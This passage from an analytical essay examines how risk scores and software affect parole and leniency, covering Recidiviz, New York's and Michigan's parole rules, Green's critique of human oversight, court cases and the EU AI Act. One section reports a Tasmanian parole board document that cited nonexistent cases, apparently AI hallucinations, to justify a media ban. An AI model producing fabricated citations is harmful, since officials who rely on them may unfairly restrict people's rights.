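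The trial could affect people's later chances of parole, though it doesn't decide who leaves prison. Men at higher security levels have less access to vocational training and higher education, so a man wrongly rated as dangerous might complete fewer courses and have less to show a parole board. Continuous updating could also help prisoners. Many federal prisoners wait months for a lower rating, but a man in the trial who had stopped getting into trouble might not have to. It isn't clear whether staff can override the rating or what part AI plays in it. The state says the tool uses "evidence-based and historical data" and doesn't call it AI.

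Recidiviz also offers tools that work more like a search, helping prison departments find people who already qualify for a programme, a lower security level or release. This may be the least controversial use of software in this field, because the law or the department has already set the criteria and the tools only find people whom busy staff have overlooked.

### The cases that did not exist

Software that helps officials with paperwork can still do serious harm. Susan Neill-Fraser left prison on parole in Tasmania in 2022, after serving 13 years for murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, on their yacht. She has always said she is innocent. In 2024 the state's parole board barred her from telling the media so, directly or indirectly, and in 2025 extended the ban to statements through other people.

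The board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, Ben Hancock. When Neill-Fraser challenged the ban in court, the document was found to cite legal cases that did not exist and give false examples of similar conditions elsewhere. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* describes these inventions as probably "AI hallucinations", plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce.

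The board withdrew the condition in August 2026, and the Supreme Court of Tasmania formally lifted it on 15 September. Justice Stephen Estcourt held that the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness and that the condition was legally unreasonable and uncertain, as The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports. Genuine citations would not have fixed all of these faults, since even without using AI, a board can treat someone unfairly or write a condition too vague to follow.

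The board first needed to look up the cases, which anyone with access to a legal database could have done in minutes. At least one Australian tribunal already requires this. Since January 2026, the Personal Injury Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to verify that the cases they cite exist and are accurate and relevant, according to Carter Newell's *The Chatbot Made Me Do It*. A general policy isn't enough. Tasmania's justice department had a policy on AI use, and after the ruling the attorney-general asked the department's head to remind staff to follow it.

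The person affected also needs to see the document, preferably before the board decides. Neill-Fraser's lawyers had a strong reason to check the citations, but the board had little reason to doubt them because its own secretary had written them. The ban lasted about two years, until the legal challenge ended it. The Human Rights Law Centre, which brought her case, complains of the "largely unchecked powers" of Australian parole boards in *Legal challenge filed against Tasmanian Parole Board’s decision to gag free speech*. An American prisoner might never discover such an error, because under *Greenholtz* a parole board doesn't have to identify the evidence behind a refusal.

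Nobody outside the board yet knows whether this was an isolated failure. The day after the ruling, Cassy O'Connor, a Greens member of Tasmania's parliament, asked how widely the board uses AI and what checks exist, in *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied* (O'Connor, 2026). The state has since commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to review the board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the review will cover any other matters in which someone gave the board unreliable AI material, but will not decide whether any individual broke a rule. Tasmania's Supreme Court has issued guidelines on generative AI, but they apply to documents for its own proceedings, which would not normally include a secretary's memo to the parole board.

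Omissions are harder to notice than invented cases, which are relatively easy to catch by checking whether the case exists. If a program summarised a prisoner's 900-page file and left out a letter from the officer whose life he had saved, every sentence in the summary could be true. A board member would have to read the file to find out what was missing, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

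### Who is left off the list?

A search tool makes some of the same mistakes as a risk score, but the immediate harm is usually smaller. Someone whom a risk score wrongly rates as dangerous may spend extra years in prison, while a search tool that wrongly flags someone as deserving wastes some of a lawyer's time.

Suppose 500 of a state's 10,000 prisoners have sentences that a judge would shorten if she saw their files. A tool flags 600 people and is right about 300 of them. Lawyers with time to read 600 files would find 300 good cases with the tool, compared with about 30 if they chose files at random. The tool is worth using, but it misses the other 200 people, including about 12 of the 30 whom the lawyers would have found at random.

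These 200 are unlikely to be a random group. A tool that works from sentencing records will miss people whose case for release rests on illness or change, and one that looks for excellent prison records will miss people who could not get into courses. Law firms passed over Charles because his rehabilitation was not "exemplary", and a program that copied their standard would pass him over too. Lawyers can limit the harm by continuing to read letters from prisoners the tool did not flag.

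The more serious risk is that officials will count the lack of a flag against someone. In the example, 5 percent of all prisoners have a good case, but only about 2 percent of those the tool did not flag do. A judge who knew nothing else about an unflagged prisoner would be right to think him less likely to have a good case. Once she has read his file, the missing flag should make little difference, because the tool had less information about him than she does. But officials may use advice to protect themselves from blame, as Kentucky's bail judges seem to have done. A judge who frees someone the tool did not flag would have no such protection, and a reporter could ask why she went beyond the list.

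No study has tested whether this happens with search tools. The closest evidence comes from U.S. immigration detention, where releases fell after the agency's program stopped recommending them. That program gave advice on every case, so it probably influenced decisions more than a list that most officials never see would.

A search tool could also become an official requirement, as Louisiana's TIGER did. A court overwhelmed with requests for shorter sentences might hear only those that a program had flagged. The 200 people in the example would then be in Alexander's position, with good cases that nobody was allowed to hear.

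## Which rules keep leniency possible when a score is used?

The usual safeguard for a risk score is a rule that a person must make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies, including laws and guidelines, and concluded that they offer little protection. Twenty of them restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an official can satisfy them by approving whatever the computer suggests. Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it.

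Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, cites experiments and field studies showing that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Training helps but doesn't solve the problem, and explaining an algorithm can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. He also cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight in simulated bail and sentencing decisions when they were shown a risk score. A parole commissioner who is free to override a score could therefore still think less about mercy because of it.

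The Dane County bail judge rejected almost half of the harsh recommendations, so bail judges seem to defer to these tools less than Green fears. But Green also reports that American judges who override the tools often do so to be harsher, so the power to override doesn't favour leniency on its own. He would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before adopting it, test how staff respond to it, and get approval from the public or an elected body.

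His objection applies to any rule that relies on officials to notice a score's mistakes. Stopping scores from closing hearings and keeping a power of mercy outside the scored process both avoid it entirely. A right to correct a score relies on the prisoner, who has the most reason to check it. Logging overrides lets outsiders find patterns that no single official would notice. Having officials record a view before they see the score has some experimental support. Regular rescoring repairs the tool. A duty to give reasons does least to meet the objection, because a board can write reasons without thinking any differently.

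### Opening hearings without closing them

Under this rule, a low score can bring a hearing forward or make release more likely, but no score can take a hearing away. Under Louisiana's threshold, a high score can. The federal credit system is in between because people with high scores can petition a warden.

Michigan uses a score to set how long people refused parole can wait for another review. Its parole guidelines combine the offence, criminal record, conduct and programmes in prison, age and statistical risk into a score that gives each person a high, average or low probability of parole. The Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953* requires the board to review people it has refused, except those serving life, at least once a year if their probability is high or average, and at least every two years if it is low. The board can wait up to five years only if a majority finds, among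 other things, that an earlier review would cause more harm to a victim or the victim's family.

Keeping leniency possible mainly takes commissioners' time. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, the Vera Institute's study of 168 refusals in New York, Heller, Cherrell Green and colleagues (2021) calculated that a full board of 19 would have just over 500 cases per commissioner, but the actual number had recently approached or passed 1,000. Only 12 commissioners were serving in May 2018, according to *New York State Parole Board Failures in Staffing and Performance* (2018), in which the Parole Preparation Project blames the vacancies for shorter interviews. A legislature that opens hearings to more people without paying for more commissioners may give everyone a worse hearing. Michigan's board can save some time by releasing many low-risk people without an interview.

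### Three rules for 1,000 people

In a hypothetical state, 1,000 people are eligible for parole. A risk tool rates 500 of them low, 300 medium and 200 high. If released, 10 percent of the low group, 30 percent of the medium group and 60 percent of the high group would have a new arrest within three years, which makes 260 people. The other 740 would not. (The three rates are close to PATTERN's for men at the minimum, low and medium levels, although PATTERN's also include returns to custody.) The state could use the scores in three ways:

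- **Threshold.** Only people rated low get a hearing, and the board releases 60 percent of them.
- **Advisory score.** Everyone gets a hearing with the score in the file. The board releases 60 percent of the low group, 40 percent of the medium group and 15 percent of the high group.
- **Score that can only help.** The board must release people rated low unless it finds a specific reason not to, and it releases 90 percent of them. It doesn't see medium or high ratings, and it releases 50 percent of the medium group and 25 percent of the high group.

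The advisory figures are loosely based on Michigan. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Parole Board Decisions Report* (2021) shows that between June 2020 and May 2021 the board granted parole in 58 percent of cases with a high probability of parole, 42 percent of those with an average probability and 14 percent of those with a low probability. The other figures are assumptions.

| | Threshold | Advisory score | Score that can only help |
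|---|---|---|---|
| Released from the low group | 300 | 300 | 450 |
| Released from the medium group | 0 | 120 | 150 |
| Released from the high group | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total released** | **300** | **450** | **650** |
| Released, new arrest within three years | 30 | 84 | 120 |
| Kept in prison, would have had no new arrest | 470 | 374 | 210 |

The score that can only help leads to 200 more releases than the advisory score and 36 more people with a new arrest. Of the extra releases, 150 come from the low group, and 15 of those people have a new arrest. The other 50 come from the medium and high groups, and 21 of those people have a new arrest. Presuming release for people rated low therefore adds fewer new arrests per extra release (10%) than hiding unfavourable scores (42%). A state could adopt only the presumption, in which case it would release 600 people, of whom 99 would have a new arrest.

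### What leniency costs in safety

Critics object that one-way rules throw away information. A board that can't consider a high score will release some people it would otherwise have kept in prison, and the victims of their crimes will not have agreed to take that risk. The example supports a stronger version of this objection. If the state combined its threshold with a presumption of release, it would release 450 people, all rated low, and 45 would have a new arrest. With the advisory score, it would release the same number of people, but 84 would have a new arrest.

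Supporters can reply that most prisoners will leave eventually, so refusing parole often only delays a crime. Safe & Just Michigan's *Denying parole at first eligibility* (2009) analysed 76,721 cases of people first released between 1986 and 1999. It concluded that keeping people in prison for a year or two past their minimum sentence did not significantly improve public safety. But the study comes from a group that campaigns for fewer people in prison, and Kuziemko found in Georgia that extra months in prison reduced returns to prison. Refusing parole also protects the public while the person is still in prison.

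A better reply is that a threshold keeps the board from considering some people who would have no new arrest. In the example, there are 290 of them, all with medium or high ratings. The calculation assumes that the board can't tell them apart from the others in their rating group. If it can do so even slightly, as Georgia's board apparently could, fewer of the people it releases will be arrested than the table shows.

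The objection is convincing against hiding high scores, at least when the board is predicting danger. It is much weaker against giving everyone a hearing, because a board can see a high score, ask about it and still refuse release.

### Giving reasons for refusing someone rated low

Since 27 September 2017, the New York State Board of Parole's regulation *Parole release decision-making* has required the board to explain any refusal that goes against a person's risk scores by naming the scale it departed from and giving an "individualized reason". This duty applies only to refusals, so a commissioner who releases someone with a high score has no extra paperwork. Some agencies instead require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for any override, which makes it easier to agree with the score whether it favors release or refusal.

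New York's release rate rose sharply in 2017 and 2018, and the increase has mostly lasted. The rate was between 33 and 41 percent from 2019 to 2024, according to figures in the NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2025). It was 45 percent in October 2025, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*. The regulation may have contributed to the increase, but new commissioners joined the board in the same year, and nobody has separated the two effects.

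The board's stated reasons suggest that the regulation itself changed little. In the refusals that Heller and colleagues read, most of which involved people with low scores, the board cited only the original crime in 60 percent of cases, only public safety in 10 percent and both in 30 percent. One panel wrote that the low scores had to be "weighed against the magnitude of your crime". Another gave "an inflated opinion of yourself" as one reason for departing from low scores. These reasons arguably satisfy the regulation, but they don't tell applicants what to do before the next hearing.

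The sample is unusual because all 122 people in it were serving life and had been refused parole, and because the transcripts came from an organisation that helps people prepare for parole. A crime serious enough for a life sentence is more likely to dominate a hearing. Even so, the pattern fits Green's objection, because the board could comply with the rule without giving more weight to the score or to rehabilitation.

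Michigan has gone further by limiting which reasons count. Its board already needed "substantial and compelling" reasons to depart from the guidelines, but in practice these could be vague. Buddin, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, gives "lacks empathy" as an example. In the year to May 2021 the board refused 902 people with a high probability of parole. The corrections department's report lists "Risk to Community" as the reason for all 3,508 refusals that year, although the prisoners may have received fuller explanations.

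A law passed in 2018 lists 11 reasons the board may refuse parole to someone rated as having a high probability of parole. They include serious misconduct, threats, refusing a required programme, a pending criminal charge and an inadequate release plan. If the plan is inadequate, the board must explain what is wrong with it so that the prisoner can fix it. The seriousness of the original crime isn't on the list. The law doesn't cover people serving life, such as those in the New York sample, or crimes committed before 12 December 2018.

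Few of the people covered could have reached a parole hearing by 2021, so that year's figures can't be used to test the list. They do show that the board was not becoming more lenient before the list could have had much effect. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Parole Board Decisions Report* (2019) shows that in the year to November 2018 the board granted parole in 62 percent of cases with a high probability of parole, 47 percent with an average one and 22 percent with a low one. All three rates had fallen by 2021.

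Reasons also matter less if nobody can challenge them. Michigan's legislature ended prisoners' right to appeal refusals in 1998, but prosecutors and victims can still appeal grants, according to the Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending, an advocacy group. In a case published by FindLaw, a prisoner named McBrayer, who was serving 20 to 40 years, scored well above the threshold for a high probability of parole. The board granted him parole in 2011, 2015 and 2018, and each time the decision was reversed after the victim or the prosecutor appealed. When only grants can be appealed, a careful board member has another reason to refuse. New York prisoners can appeal, but Heller and colleagues report that only about 11 percent of refusals are overturned, and the remedy is a new interview rather than release.

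A closed list also has a drawback. A prisoner might behave perfectly for years and then tell the board that his victim deserved to die. If he had a high probability of parole, Michigan's board would have to release him unless a recent psychological evaluation had found him dangerous or another listed reason applied. Legislators could add a reason for such cases, but a vague one would let the old practice return.

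### Deciding before seeing the score

A board could ask members to read the file, interview the prisoner and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. They could then revise that decision once they saw it. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they had made a preliminary decision first. These results are promising, but they don't show that parole commissioners would become more lenient or even more accurate.

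The rule would also let reviewers identify the decisions that the score changed. Suppose commissioners provisionally favour release in 100 cases with high scores and still favour it in 70 after seeing the scores. A reviewer can read the other 30 files to see whether the score added something the commissioners had missed or merely frightened them. Without the first vote, nobody could distinguish these 30 cases from those the commissioners would have refused anyway.

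Casting a provisional vote before seeing the score and a final vote after takes little extra time if the score is a separate document, but the delay is harder to avoid if the score appears throughout the file. Blame is a bigger problem. If a parolee commits a serious crime, a reporter who obtained both votes could write that the commissioner saw a warning and ignored it. Keeping individual provisional votes confidential and publishing only totals would reduce the pressure to vote no.

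### Seeing and correcting the score

A prisoner needs to see the answers used for his score before the hearing, have somebody check the ones he disputes, and get a new score if any are wrong. Glenn Rodríguez couldn't get anyone to correct a disputed answer on his COMPAS form. In one New York case, the unit that handles parole appeals had written that a man's COMPAS ratings for history of violence and risk of absconding were "high" when both were "medium". The court ordered a new administrative review because the mistake might have affected the decision.

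This right takes staff time, and some prisoners will dispute accurate answers. It also helps correct only some errors. A prisoner can notice that a form gives the wrong number of disciplinary reports, but not that a programmer has swapped two formulas, as happened in the Netherlands, so an agency still needs outsiders to check the program.

People who have been through parole want help with more than the score. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) sent a survey of ten open questions to men who had won parole in California. The 31 who completed it had served a median of 17 years, and most were Hispanic. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons.

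The men wanted an app to collect certificates and other evidence of change and sort it under the headings the board uses. They also wanted explanations of terms such as "insight", practice hearings, lists of employers, and Spanish translations for their families. They asked for this kind of help more than for programs that would make parole decisions or detect commissioners' bias. One man thought a commissioner who went against an AI system's favourable assessment should have to "clearly articulate why", which is close to New York's rule.

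Several believed that commissioners expected Hispanic men to sound uneducated and treated those who spoke well as manipulative, so better preparation might not help. An app that taught everyone the board's preferred words could make this worse, since commissioners might come to expect those words or distrust them. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that the board's expectations could shift this way. They suggest building tools for families, who can use the internet and pass on what they learn by letter, phone or visit.

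The survey can't show how common these experiences are. It was small and included only men from one state who had eventually succeeded, recruited through personal contacts and organisations that help people after prison. It is better evidence of what a tool for prisoners should do than of how commissioners think.

### Keeping scores up to date

A person's score should change when the person changes. PATTERN follows this rule in principle but not always in practice, and Louisiana's TIGER doesn't follow it at all. The evidence for the rule is fairly good, since people whose PATTERN scores fell in prison reoffended less.

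Green's argument supports it too. He would change or stop using a tool that leaves out something essential to the decision, because he doubts that officials can reliably add the missing consideration themselves. Tools also need regular checks against what happens to people after release. New York requires a "periodically-validated" instrument, and Michigan's corrections department must examine at least every two years how its guidelines relate to parolees' reoffending.

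The rule costs money, because a prison system that rewards people for courses has to provide enough of them and reassess people on time. Michigan's law makes some allowance for shortages by barring its board from treating someone as having refused a programme if he couldn't complete it for reasons beyond his control.

### Counting overrides

Whenever a decision departs from a score, an agency could record whether it was more lenient or harsher, and the person's race. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, and New York's release rates show why. From 2016 to 2021, the board released 40 percent of white applicants and 33 percent of applicants of colour. From 2022 to March 2025, it released 46 percent and 33 percent. The gap widened even though the board already had to explain refusals, because reasons in individual cases don't reveal a pattern across thousands.

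Those rates don't account for people's crimes, records or scores, so they can't show how much of the gap is bias. A log of overrides would allow a closer comparison. If the board refused 50 percent of low-scoring white applicants and 65 percent of low-scoring Black applicants, differences in scores could not explain the gap, though differences in crimes might.

Michigan must report each year how many people the parole board refused despite their high probability of parole. The report has to break the refusals down by reason and type of crime, and show how long people have been held past their minimum sentence. The law doesn't require a breakdown by race.

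Publishing the log could discourage leniency, because anyone looking for someone to blame after a crime could use it to find commissioners who release people with high scores. Heller and colleagues want New York to publish decisions by commissioner and by the applicant's race, which would show which commissioners almost never grant release as well as which often do. Publishing harsh and lenient overrides together, with reoffending rates for the people released, would be fairer than counting only the releases that were followed by a new crime.

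### Mercy without a score

Green argues that the more a decision depends on individual discretion, the smaller the part an algorithm should play. He also wants evidence that a tool's predictions are accurate before anyone uses it, and no such evidence can exist for mercy. On Green's reasoning, officials should decide whether to show mercy without a score for it. They might still consult a risk score when they consider danger as a separate question.

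Federal compassionate release is one model, because it lets a judge consider someone's illness or age even if PATTERN's rating stops that person from using credits to leave early. Victor, the hypothetical murderer with a year to live, could also ask a governor for mercy even after a board refused him for showing no remorse.

The power to grant clemency isn't enough by itself, because governors and presidents seldom use it, and having a lawyer or powerful friends helps. It can even give a parole board an excuse to be harsher, if members tell themselves that the governor can deal with the sad cases. To be useful, clemency needs staff, a way for people without lawyers to apply, and published figures on who succeeds.

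Legislators and boards can also protect moral considerations in a hearing that uses a score. New York's regulation requires the board to consider the "diminished culpability of youth" when someone is serving a life sentence for a crime they committed before turning 18. Under the same regulation, explaining a crime by the person's immaturity should not by itself count as a lack of insight.

### What courts and legislators require

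American courts have done little to require these rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence that a judge had imposed after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. He argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers used to calculate the scores. It allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits.

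Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The court accepted the score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. If a score may not change any decision, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, a warning won't remove its mistakes. The ruling concerned sentencing in one state, so it doesn't give parole applicants elsewhere a right to see or correct a score.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada imposed a stronger duty on the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life, argued that five of the service's psychological and risk tools had not been shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. The court held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep information about prisoners accurate, because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without adequate research. The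 court did not find that the tools were biased or order Ewert's release, and it rejected his constitutional claims. But it made the service responsible for checking the tools it uses, a task a prisoner could not realistically do himself.

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these ideas. It classes as high-risk any AI system that law enforcement authorities, including those that carry out sentences, use to assess the risk of reoffending. Providers must test the system's accuracy, document its limits and build it to keep logs. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand and override it and are aware that they may trust it too much. Green criticised the 2021 draft for assuming that this kind of oversight works, and the final Act still depends on it.

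Most of these duties have not started. An amendment published on 24 July 2026 moved the date for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems on the market before that date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though the Act requires public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. It is also unclear whether a simple points table counts as AI.

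The EU AI Act already bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a person's crimes, so most parole tools would probably be lawful. A separate EU directive restricts fully automated decisions in criminal justice. Under that directive, a threshold like Louisiana's, which closes a case before any official has considered it, would at least need a way for the prisoner to have a person review the case.

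### Waiving other penalties and refusals

Tax officials can cancel a late-filing penalty, benefit offices can lift a sanction, and consulates can reconsider a visa refusal. If they use a score, most of the same rules as for release decisions make sense. A low score can speed up a favourable decision, but a high one shouldn't stop someone from asking for leniency. People should be able to correct the facts behind their score, and the agency should explain any refusal that goes against a favourable one. It should also count how often officials override the score in each direction. Some mistakes will still stay hidden, since a consulate never learns whether someone it refused would have obeyed the visa's conditions.

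Other parts of the argument depend on conditions specific to prison. Someone may serve 20 years before a parole hearing, which gives them time to change and is a strong reason to update the score. There is much less to reassess with a late tax return. Prisoners also can't easily collect documents or use the internet, so they need more help correcting a record than most taxpayers do.

The most important difference is who is harmed by mistaken leniency. If a tax office wrongly cancels a £100 penalty, it loses £100 and may be able to recover it. It could afford to cancel first penalties automatically and ignore high scores. A parole board that did the same would put other people at risk of irreversible harm. Child protection is closer to parole. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score when they decide whether to investigate a family, and a child may suffer if they wrongly decide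 not to.
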